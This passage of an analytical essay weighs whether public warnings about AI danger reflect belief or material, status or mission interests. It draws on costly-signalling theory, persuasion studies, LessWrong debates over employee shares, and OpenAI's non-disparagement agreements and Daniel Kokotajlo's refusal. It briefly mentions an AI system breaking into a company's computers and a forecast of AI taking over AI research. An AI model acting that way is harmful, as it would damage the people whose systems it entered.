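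The delay in November seemed to have the opposite effect. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This doesn't prove, as a critic might claim, that caution raises a company's share price. The prospectus had already disclosed a training delay, so the news was partly old. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and a breakthrough of that sort could move the price by itself.

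The shares were already volatile. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that they fell by more than 10% on their second day of trading, as a sell-off spread through AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that they dipped below the offer price of $83 in the week before the announcement, then rose about 8% to $98.85 on the news. That implies a price of about $91.50 just before the announcement, so they had already risen at least 10% from their low for some other reason.

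The evidence on sales is weaker. Anthropic said that the government's ban, which followed the company's dispute with the military, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But it made that claim in a lawsuit, where a plaintiff has an incentive to make the damage look large. The loss would also have come from refusing a contract term, not from issuing a warning.

The only evidence on hiring is Amodei's own account. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries about how far to trust the reasons recruits give. People who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may praise its responsible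 practices whether or not those practices influenced their decision.

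## The view that costly warnings refute the interest account

It is hard to tell whether an AI company gains from alarm, so defenders of the warnings prefer to cite individuals. They point to academics who never owned shares in an AI company, and to researchers such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who was willing to give up millions of dollars of OpenAI shares to be free to criticise the company. If people like these also give warnings, the defenders say, profit can't be the reason.

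Stated in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If material interest explained the warnings, the people who warn would be people who expected to gain from it, or whose payers did.
2. AI companies stand to lose from alarm, because a public that believed AI might kill everyone would have the industry shut down.
3. Some researchers have warned at a price that nobody would pay for a claim they did not believe.
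4. Other people were warning years before there was an AI company to pay them.
5. Therefore, material interest does not explain these people's warnings, and they probably believe what they say.

### A frightened public as a threat to the industry

Defenders find the charge of marketing odd because a warning that AI might end the world is a reason to shut AI companies down. A government that believed this warning would accept far more damage to those companies than one worried about unemployed translators or biased image generators, so an executive who wanted light regulation would do better to talk about these smaller harms.

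Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, add in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* that the companies routinely play down the danger. Altman had written about the threat to humanity in 2015, but they write that he left it out when he addressed Congress in 2023, and instead listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. He had not dropped the subject, since he signed the public statement about extinction the same year. But if he thought that talk of extinction would win him favourable laws, he had good reason to raise it at the hearing.

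The premise holds only if the public believes the warning and acts on it. Many people find talk of extinction so outlandish that they hear it only as boasting. An executive who counts on this reaction can enjoy the publicity at little risk. Suppose a warning adds $5 billion to the value of a $500 billion company and raises the chance of a shutdown by half a percentage point. The expected loss is $2.5 billion, so the warning is profitable. If the warning instead raises the chance by two points, the expected loss is $10 billion and the executive would do better financially to keep quiet.

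Issuing a warning was presumably a safer gamble for executives in 2023 than it is now. SoftBank's shares fell 10% after Amodei's September 2026 essay, which suggests that investors have begun to take a slowdown seriously. The same warning from an executive is therefore somewhat better evidence of belief today than it was three years ago.

Defenders also treat some of the companies' conduct as a costly signal, including their spending on safety research and the structure that let OpenAI's non-profit board dismiss its chief executive. However, safety research can have ordinary commercial reasons, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra could. OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, so the company had given up less control than it seemed.

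### When a cost separates believers from pretenders

The economic theory of costly signals began with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which examines how an employer can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. In its simplest example, an able worker is worth a wage of 2 and a less able one a wage of 1. Education teaches them nothing useful, but the able find it easier, so an amount *y* of education costs a less able person *y* and an able person only *y*/2.

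Now suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y\** raises anyone's wage by 1. Reaching it costs a less able applicant *y\**, so he doesn't bother if *y\** is more than 1. It costs an able applicant half as much, so she finds it worthwhile as long as *y\** is less than 2. If the employer sets *y\** anywhere between 1 and 2, only able applicants reach it, and their education reveals their ability even though it did nothing to improve it. If *y\** is below 1, everyone reaches it and the employer learns nothing. If it is above 2, nobody tries to reach it.

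Warnings about AI work slightly differently, since a believer and a pretender who resign from the same job lose roughly the same money. They differ in what they get for it. Both can enjoy the private rewards of warning, such as attention, speaking fees and offers of other work. Only the believer also values getting the warning out. If *c* is the cost, *g* the private rewards and *b* the extra value to a believer, a pretender warns when *g* is greater than *c*, and a believer warns when *g* + *b* is greater than *c*. The warning separates them only if

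*g* < *c* < *g* + *b*.

A hypothetical researcher would lose $2 million in shares by resigning and criticising her employer. If the private rewards of doing so are worth $400,000 to anyone, and a believer would pay another $2.6 million to make the danger known, then a believer would accept any cost up to $3 million and a pretender any cost up to $400,000. The table shows what happens when these sums change.

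| Situation | Expected cost | Expected private rewards | Does a pretender warn? | Does a believer warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loses $2 million in shares | $2 million | $400,000 | No | Yes |
| She has only $300,000 in shares to lose | $300,000 | $400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| She has $5 million in shares to lose | $5 million | $400,000 | No | No |
| She also expects $2 million from a later book and job | $2 million | $2.4 million | Yes | Yes |
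| She sees a one in ten chance of losing the $2 million | $200,000 | $400,000 | Yes | Yes |

Only the warning in the top row is evidence of what she believes. In the bottom two rows, a newspaper could still report, accurately enough, that she had put $2 million at stake.

Later rewards weaken the signal only to the extent that she expected them. If she saw a one in five chance of the book and the job, they were worth another $400,000 to her when she resigned. That would bring her private rewards to $800,000, and a pretender would still not have resigned. Wealth and fame years later don't by themselves show that her sacrifice was a sham.

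The same reasoning applies to a loss that never happens. Suppose the company threatens to cancel her shares and then backs down. Her resignation is as good a signal as if she had lost them, provided she was sure the company would carry out the threat, but a poor one if she knew it had never done so to anyone. A letter she wrote to her lawyer beforehand would be better evidence of what she expected than her bank balance afterwards.

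Believing the warning also lowers the cost of giving it. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years has little use for shares that she can't sell for ten years, so she gives up less than their stated value suggests. This strengthens the signal, because someone who only pretends to believe this expects to be around to spend the money and so faces the full loss. Spence relied on the same kind of difference in cost.

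In the example, nobody warns when the stakes are $5 million. Similarly, a company that pays its staff very well could employ hundreds of people who privately believe in the danger, and none of them might resign. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they think the work is safe. This answers critics who sometimes ask why so few employees have left if the danger is so obvious.

In practice, the $400,000 is the hardest figure to estimate, because it has to include everything a pretender would enjoy about giving the warning, and much of that never appears in a contract. Defenders of the view tend to count the shares carefully and leave this figure out, which makes almost any sacrifice look conclusive.

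### Warnings from before the companies

The argument from chronology does not depend on such an estimate. DeepMind, the oldest of the leading AI companies, was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger of machines more intelligent than people before any of these companies existed. He and Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models. The evidence for these conversations is their own account, but Yudkowsky's early writing is public and dated.

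Some warnings are older than the AI companies, so those companies can't have paid for them. This refutes the universal version of the interest account, at least if the interest is that of AI companies. It also refutes the popular idea that the industry invented the danger to sell its products.

The early advocates had no corporate incentive, but they did have a material interest, since a small research institute that depends on donations from people who worry about AI needs those people to keep worrying. This interest seems unlikely to explain much, because few donors cared about the subject at the time, and people with the skills for the work could probably have earned more writing software.

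The argument from chronology does little to refute the average version of the interest account. If interest raised the general level of alarm by half, there would still have been some alarm before the companies arrived, and more afterwards. Defenders can cite *Machines of Loving Grace* against this version, since Amodei published that very hopeful essay about life with powerful AI in 2024, while Anthropic was raising money. But critics can cite alarming essays that came out close to a share listing, and a handful of essays on each side isn't enough to test the claim.

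The chronology barely weakens the selection version. If, for example, fifty people were giving these warnings in 2005 and five thousand give them now, the chronology shows that companies did not create the original fifty, but it does not explain how the rest found jobs and audiences. Kayser-Bril complained that Ursula von der Leyen repeated what industry leaders had told her, and that complaint does not depend on whether somebody else had said it first on a blog.

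The early warnings also had some influence on the companies. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make AI safer, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was reckless. So it isn't surprising that the companies' executives still talk about danger, and marketing isn't needed to explain it. A critic can answer that the founders could have responded to a terrible danger in other ways, but chose one that made them extremely rich.

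Yudkowsky and Soares also list people who are worried today and have no stake in an AI company, including academics, the late Pope and members of Congress. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that she had to stay an optimist and put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". It would be hard to accuse Khan of marketing for the technology industry, since her agency was suing several of its largest companies. But people with no stake may have taken their view from people who have one, so Khan's opinion counts as independent evidence only to the extent that she checked the arguments herself.

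### What persuades an audience

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not argue about motives, and ask readers to consider how very intelligent machines would behave. This is good advice for anyone with the time and training to follow it, but most people have to decide whom to trust. Psychologists have studied for decades how people react to speakers who argue against their own interest.

In an early study by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that people found him very persuasive, though a criminal would normally have little credibility.

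*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a more elaborate experiment by Wood, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of its waste. Major changes risked financial trouble for the company, and gradual ones risked permanently polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor then argued for the environment. Some participants knew whether he had been affiliated with industrial or environmental interests. Others knew whether he was speaking to company workers or to an audience of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

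The lawyer was more persuasive when his position went against his past or his listeners' wishes. When he said what people expected, they distrusted him for different reasons. If his past explained the speech, they thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was telling his listeners what they wanted to hear, people thought he was insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

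A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn the public about AI has answered the suspicion of reporting bias. But if he has spent ten years among people who worry about AI, his warning is what we would expect from his background. An audience that knew both facts would probably think him sincere and still wonder whether he had heard the other side.

Trust of this kind has a drawback. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, describe earlier work by Priester and Petty, who varied the quality of the arguments as well as the position that the speaker took. When the speaker argued against his own interest, people trusted him more but distinguished less between strong arguments and weak ones. The effect was clearest among people who didn't much enjoy thinking. Wood found something similar in a follow-up study with 288 students, who remembered fewer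 of a speaker's arguments when he contradicted his known leanings than when they knew nothing about his leanings. (Her thesis contradicts itself on which speaker changed more minds, so it is no help on that point.)

Petty and colleagues also tested whether it matters whose interest the speaker argues against. They had 66 students read the opening of an essay by "Bill Johnston", a Black student, about who should receive a scholarship. In one pair of essays he recommended either himself or another finalist, and in the other pair either minority students or the children of alumni. Readers trusted him more when he recommended the other finalist instead of himself, but not when he argued against his own group. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's group can look disloyal as well as selfless. Doing so still surprised people, and a second experiment found that they examined the message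 more closely.

People may be suspicious of an employee who publicly criticises his company without giving up anything himself. That suspicion may help them judge his arguments better than the trust they would give a critic who had made sacrifices.

Outside the laboratory, Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections. The working paper (Knight and Chiang, 2008) uses surveys of 32,014 people during the 2000 and 2004 campaigns to compare how each newspaper's readers planned to vote before and after its endorsement. The most predictable endorsements in 2000, from the New York Times for Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News for George W. Bush, won over less than 1% of their readers. Surprising endorsements from the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times won over about 3%.

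The paper also models how much readers ought to learn from an endorsement. A newspaper gets some information about the candidates and endorses the Democrat if that information is favourable enough. A right-leaning newspaper sets a higher bar, *p*. The credibility of an endorsement of the Democrat is φ(*p*)/(1 − Φ(*p*)), where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The authors put the chance of endorsing Gore at 90% for the New York Times and 17% for the Dallas Morning News, which gives credibilities of about 0.2 and 1.5. If both newspapers were equally well informed, readers would have learned between seven and eight times as much from a Gore endorsement in the Dallas Morning News as from one in the New York Times.

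The readers behaved roughly as they should under the model. The study was not an experiment, and the result is weaker after adjusting for separate trends among each newspaper's readers, but it suggests that ordinary people can discount a source sensibly when they know its leanings. More generally, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, found that credible sources usually persuade more, but that credibility can be a liability under certain conditions.

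None of these studies shows that audiences can recognise a real sacrifice. The newspaper readers had years to learn their paper's slant, and the psychologists told their participants about the speaker's interests. The public hears about an AI researcher's sacrifice from the researcher or from a headline, and probably won't find out from either how likely the loss was or what alternatives the researcher had. People will then be as impressed by a researcher who saw a one in ten chance of losing $2 million as by one who expected to lose it, although only the second has given good evidence of believing the warning.

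An audience's trust also benefits whoever receives it, so it counts as a private reward. If audiences become readier to admire people who seem to have made a sacrifice, a pretender gains more by seeming to make one. Giving up $1 million would have ruled out pretenders when the rewards were $400,000, but it would not if a following came to be worth $1.5 million to anyone who could attract it.

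## The view that status and mission explain costly warnings

A researcher who resigns from an AI company and loses $2 million in shares seems not to be warning for profit, but critics reply that she may have given up the money for something else she wanted. Many people accept lower pay for other benefits. A computer scientist who stays at a university for $200,000 a year when she could earn $500,000 in industry gives up $1.5 million in five years. People don't usually take this as proof of deep conviction, because she may simply like the freedom or being a professor.

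Critics of AI warnings suspect that the people who give them have a stake either in esteem, attention or standing within a group (a status interest) or in the success of a cause they have committed to (a mission interest). A status interest could lead people to overstate their beliefs, whereas a mission interest is more likely to change those beliefs.

### Esteem as payment

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called honour and prestige symbolic capital, because people can accumulate them, spend money to get them and later turn them back into material advantages. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1977), he describes Kabyle farmers in Algeria who bought a second yoke of oxen after the harvest, supposedly to tread the grain. They lacked the fodder to keep the animals and had to sell them before the autumn ploughing, when oxen would have been useful. The purchase made no sense as farming,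 but it suggested a good harvest in late summer, when families negotiated marriages.

Bourdieu later described artistic circles that admire visible indifference to money, so that a poet who sells badly may have higher standing than one who sells well. If people who worry about AI form such a circle, a researcher gains more standing in it the more shares she gives up.

This would weaken the costly signal. A pretender who expects private rewards of $400,000 accepts any loss up to that sum. Now suppose each dollar lost also buys *k* dollars' worth of admiration. A pretender then accepts any cost *c* for which $400,000 + *kc* is greater than *c*, which means any cost below

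$400,000 / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, the limit doubles to $800,000. It reaches $2 million only if *k* is 0.8, and few people who hold most of their wealth in shares would value admiration that highly. So esteem can explain moderate sacrifices much more easily than ruinous ones.

The press treats the sacrifice as news. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put Jacob Coxon's surrendered Anthropic shares in the headline. Two days later, Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more about his own, which had come two weeks earlier. A critic could say that Benton spoke up because he had seen how warmly people received Coxon, but someone who believed in the warning would also have chosen a moment when the public was already listening.

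Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people hide motives like these from themselves as well as from others. In one of their examples, charity donors say they want to help, yet only about 1% of gifts to public charities are anonymous. The donors aren't lying about wanting to help, but the wish for credit affects how, when and how much they give.

In his letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng describes how the same thing could happen gradually with AI. He says he has seen people begin with mild statements about the dangers, receive some attention or praise, and become more alarmist. After a few steps, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. Ng gives no names or numbers. He admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies.

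The law professor Ryan Calo knew many of the people who signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, and thought most of them sincere. Writing in Undark that year, he still suspected that social and market forces were at work, and argued that talk of extinction raises the status of the people closest to AI. This status differs from a dissident's because the public may be impressed by anyone who builds something so powerful, including researchers who never resign or give up any money.

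### Commitment to a cause

Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI has a stake in being right, even if the work brings no money or fame. If the public comes to share the fear, the decade was well spent and the movement grows. But if the danger turns out to be modest, the advocate has wasted years and perhaps given bad advice to younger people who changed careers.

Such a person may be sincere. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that natural selection may favour self-deception, because people who don't know they are deceiving others give fewer signs of it. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested a related idea in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), a study of international debating competitions where organisers assign the sides at random. Debaters came to think that the facts favoured whichever side they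 had to defend. Their earlier opinions cannot explain this, because the sides were random.

Advocates who work to persuade people of a danger are in a similar position to the debaters every working day, as are company lobbyists who work to play it down. But most advocates, unlike the debaters, chose their side because they already believed in it, so although the experiment shows that arguing can strengthen a belief, it doesn't show how much of any advocate's belief comes from arguing.

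The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that seems reasonable to them. In one of her experiments, participants read an article saying that caffeine raised the risk of a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but there was no such difference among men.

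Motivated reasoning can sway people most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for a catastrophe that has not happened. It can do much less to sway their judgment of whether a particular AI system broke into a particular company's computers. When an advocate makes both kinds of claim, their interest in their mission is a stronger reason to doubt the forecast than to doubt the report of the break-in.

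A large sacrifice may even make the problem worse. Before resigning, the researcher could easily have dropped her belief in the danger. Afterwards, dropping it would mean admitting that she had given up $2 million because of a mistake. Her resignation is good evidence of what she believed that day, but her later statements may reflect new evidence less than her earlier ones did. Colleagues who stayed face the same pressure, because accepting the danger would mean admitting that they had helped to build something terrible.

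### The dispute over Joe Carlsmith's shares

In November 2025, people who take AI risk seriously argued over these biases in unusual detail. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a large charitable funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thought technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might well play an important part in this. He also thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try. He was joining because he thought he could do some good there.

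He had considered how working at Anthropic might bias him. His agreement with the company required approval only for writing about his own work there, and he could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and said that no longer being able to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also worried about living in an echo chamber, and was glad to have published his main views before he joined. Outsiders can compare his later writing with those earlier publications, although he declined to promise that his views would not move towards his colleagues'.

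On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, a reader named Adam asked him why he felt comfortable taking shares. Adam argued that someone who judges whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if the answer is no.

Drake Thomas, who worked on training Anthropic's models and held shares himself, replied that the shares hardly affected his decisions. He said he did not notice himself thinking about them when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly, and that if money steered him, he would put far more effort into reducing his taxes. He thought his social and professional surroundings distorted his judgement much more, and that just choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily matter ten times as much. He listed other pressures, including a secure, high-status job, the fear of hurting people's feelings, and the pleasure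 of being among the few who know what is going on.

Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders had little reason to take his word for it. His claim about Berkeley has the same weakness, since he can't observe what he would have believed in another city. But he was at least admitting to a bias that the usual conflict-of-interest rules don't cover.

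His remark about his job also shows that raising alarm isn't the only way to win esteem. Carlsmith similarly listed "bad status dynamics" and a reluctance to criticise the company among the possible harms of gathering so many safety researchers at Anthropic. A researcher there who resigns may win admiration from strangers but lose the good opinion of her colleagues. Critics who explain warnings by status therefore need to say whose esteem the researcher wants.

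An interest in the mission can also give people a reason to stay silent. Thomas had made a binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, and expected to give away most of the rest. He argued that refusing the shares would barely change his incentives, because other employees planned to give far larger sums to causes he favoured. He estimated that he would still have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

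Anthropic's donation scheme increases this effect. Relatively early employees can pledge up to half their shares, and the company adds three for each one they give. Someone with $10 million in shares who pledges half keeps $5 million and directs $20 million to charity. If the share price halves, the employee loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million. So a generous employee may find it harder than a selfish one to say something that would hurt the company.

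Carlsmith agreed with Adam that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job. Besides what he might donate, he mentioned freedom, security, helping his family and perhaps having children. This candour makes it harder to accuse him of hiding his motives, but the candour is weaker evidence about his warning. He had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and the company evidently still wanted to hire him, so he probably didn't expect the warning to do him much harm.

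### Whether shares make a warning more credible

One reader thought people should trust a warning more if the speaker owns shares, since the speaker would be calling for safety against their own financial interest. Another replied that this might work inside the company, where a colleague can say that everyone's shares will suffer. But outsiders often believe that talk of extinction is good for business, so a shareholder's warning sounds like promotion to them.

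Readers had debated the same question under an earlier LessWrong post, *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*. The post complained that nearly everyone whose job was to sound the alarm at an AI company would lose a lot of money by doing so. One reader thought the best objection to paying in cash was that an alarm from a shareholder is a costly signal, so colleagues would respect it more. He noted that the signal is weaker if the person clearly doesn't care about money, though that indifference may itself earn some trust. He still favoured cash. Another reader objected that a company should act on the size of a risk, however much it cost someone to report it.

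Both sides are partly right, because owning shares affects alarms and reassurances differently. Suppose an evaluator with valuable shares raises the alarm over 40 of every 100 dangerous models and 2 of every 100 safe ones, while an evaluator paid in cash raises it over 90 and 15. The shareholder is then 20 times as likely to raise the alarm over a dangerous model as over a safe one (40/2), and the evaluator paid in cash is 6 times as likely (90/15).

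But the shareholder also stays silent about 60 of the dangerous models, compared with 10 for the evaluator paid in cash. The shareholder is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to stay silent about a safe model as about a dangerous one (98/60), while the evaluator paid in cash is 8.5 times as likely (85/10). A company that wants to catch dangerous models should pay its evaluators in cash, even though each warning it receives will be weaker evidence of danger.

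If warnings raise Anthropic's share price, as many outsiders suspect, the shareholder's alarm loses its extra credibility. The readers who disagreed about credibility were partly disagreeing about whether alarm helps or hurts Anthropic.

One reader accepted that friends and colleagues may bias people more than shares do, and concluded that employees should refuse shares and plan how to resist their friends' influence. He thought the same applied to pessimists about AI, but that people working for a company whose product might destroy the world deserved more scrutiny.

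### An account that explains everything

Defenders of the warnings can object that the interest account was originally only about material interest, and that once critics add esteem and conscience, they can explain anything a researcher does. They could say that a researcher who stays wants the money, one who leaves wants admiration, and one who leaves quietly wants to feel virtuous.

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made a similar complaint about political science in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), with voting as one of their main examples. In the simplest theory, a person votes if *pB* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is what the voter gains if their preferred side wins, and *C* is the cost of going to the polls. If *p* is one in ten million and *B* is worth $50,000, then *pB* is half a cent, so almost nobody should vote. Since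 millions of people do, some theorists added a term *D* for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and made it as large as needed to match the turnout. Green and Shapiro objected that the theory then assumes the turnout it is supposed to explain.

Treating esteem as an interest has the same fault if the only evidence for it is the warning it is supposed to explain. Green later helped to show how to get separate evidence. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), which he wrote with Alan Gerber and Christopher Larimer, reports an experiment before a Michigan primary in 2006. The researchers sent some households a letter that listed who on their street had voted in the past, with a promise to send the neighbours an updated list after the election. Turnout was about 38% in these households, compared with 30% in households that received nothing. The letter did not change the candidates or the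 effort of voting, so the difference measures what people will do to look good to their neighbours.

The psychologist Dale Miller raises a different doubt in *The Norm of Self-Interest* (1999). He argues that people in Western societies believe self-interest drives behaviour more than it does, and that this belief works as a norm, so people feel awkward acting for a cause in which they have no stake. In one study by Miller and Rebecca Ratner, students greatly overestimated how much payment would affect other students' willingness to give blood.

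If Miller is right, critics who look for a hidden benefit behind every sacrifice are following a cultural habit. His work also challenges defenders, who treat a lost fortune as conclusive because they assume that only an overwhelming belief could overcome the desire for money. If people care less about money than most of us suppose, a researcher might give it up for a belief she holds only moderately strongly.

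### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The accounts can be tested where they predict different behaviour. The table shows what each predicts for someone with only that motive, though real people usually have several.

| Situation | Status interest | Mission interest | Plain belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own circle would disapprove of the warning | Stays silent | Warns | Warns |
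| Nobody will learn who gave the warning | Has little reason to give it | Warns if it would help the cause | Warns if it would reduce the danger |
| A colleague could deliver the warning more effectively | Wants to give it anyway | Lets the colleague do it | Lets the colleague do it |
| The evidence becomes reassuring | Follows the circle's opinion | Finds new reasons for alarm | Becomes less alarmed |

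Testing for disapproval is difficult because people belong to more than one circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about AI when most researchers in the field considered the idea silly, but a small group of readers admired him for it. Carlsmith told his future colleagues that their company might help to cause human extinction, and told readers who distrust AI companies that he was going to work for one. Neither message was an obvious way to please its audience, which is some evidence against the status explanation. But both groups admire candour, and a post that mildly annoys them can still earn a good deal of their respect.

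Anonymous warnings are better evidence against the status explanation, at least when even the person's friends don't know who wrote them. Some of the employees who signed the open letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. But a person who stays anonymous also keeps their job and shares, so the warning is no longer a costly signal. It is therefore hard for a single warning to show both that someone would give up money to make it and that they didn't want credit.

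Only an advocate's response to new evidence distinguishes mission from belief, and forecasts offer a way to check that response. Someone who says today that the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and expects to say 30% next year, should already be saying 30%. An honest forecaster therefore can't predict which way the next revision will go on average. If an advocate's estimates keep rising whatever happens, something other than evidence is probably raising them.

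Some forecasters have moved their predicted dates both earlier and later. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. That November he said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and put human-level AI at around 2030. We would not expect this from someone who defends every earlier claim. But status may have encouraged the revision, because people on LessWrong admire those who publicly change their minds.

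More recently, Lukas Finnveden and his fellow forecasters moved their dates earlier. The most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027. The biggest single reason they give is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Outsiders can check that reason, which is to the forecasters' credit. But METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, a range wide enough to leave room for motivated reasoning, and the same post calls for a pause in AI development. Since the news was alarming, someone motivated by mission would have revised in the same direction as someone persuaded by the evidence.

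Revised dates are also a fairly easy test. People campaigning to slow AI down can carry on after a three-year delay in the forecast, and may even welcome the extra time. It would be much harder for an advocate to announce that the catastrophe probably won't happen at all, because that would mean giving up the cause.

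## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is probably the best-documented case of someone risking money to be free to criticise an AI company. Journalists obtained the contracts, OpenAI changed its policy within a week of the first article, and Kokotajlo described his choice in public while he still thought he had lost the money.

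### How the agreements worked

Employees of young technology companies often receive much of their pay as shares. The shares vest, or become the employee's own, on dates set in the contract, after which employers normally treat them like salary already paid. OpenAI, however, told departing employees in its termination letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, its version of shares.

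The release included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise a company. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the agreement lasted for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares.

A few days later Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him instead that he could not take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could sell shares only at occasional events that it arranged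 or approved. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken shares from someone it excluded from these events, but that person might never be able to sell them.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024, just before his first shares would have vested. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he could have had shares worth nearly $1 million if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Offering him shares he did not yet own was more ordinary than the company's treatment of other leavers, who had to sign to keep what they had already earned.

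The secrecy clause kept recruits from learning about the agreement from people who had left, and kept anyone thinking of refusing from asking how earlier refusals had ended. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, repeats a LessWrong estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. After OpenAI gave way, Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email that freed him to criticise the company but did not mention secrecy. He had to write back for permission to disclose that the agreement had existed.

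The agreements are also good evidence that OpenAI expected accusations against itself to harm it. It would hardly have threatened people's savings to keep them quiet for life if it had believed, as some critics do, that even an alarmed resignation advertises the product. The agreements are much weaker evidence that OpenAI feared alarm about the technology, because they banned criticism of the company, and a former employee could probably still have said that AI in general might end the world.

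### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on governance and forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI that is generally smarter than people. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested shares in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told the company he thought the policy was unethical, and it accepted his decision.

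On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the shares were hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had at most about $300,000 to $350,000 in other assets. The shares may have been worth less, since OpenAI controlled when anyone could sell and capped the profit on each share, but even at half the lower estimate he was risking $850,000.

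Kokotajlo did not lose the shares in the end. Piper's first article came out on 17 May, and she later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He also said he had not known about the provision, although Vox found his signature on incorporation papers from April 2023 that contained the 60-day rule. On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

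Accounts of the case often blur whether Kokotajlo lost his shares. AIWI writes that he "forfeited" them, though it also quotes the memo saying that nobody had lost any. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) more carefully says that refusing "would have cost him" about $2 million. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented him without charge, wrote that the company had restored the shares, but quite possibly it never took them. If the 60 days ran from Kokotajlo's departure, they could not have ended before 31 May, a week after the memo.

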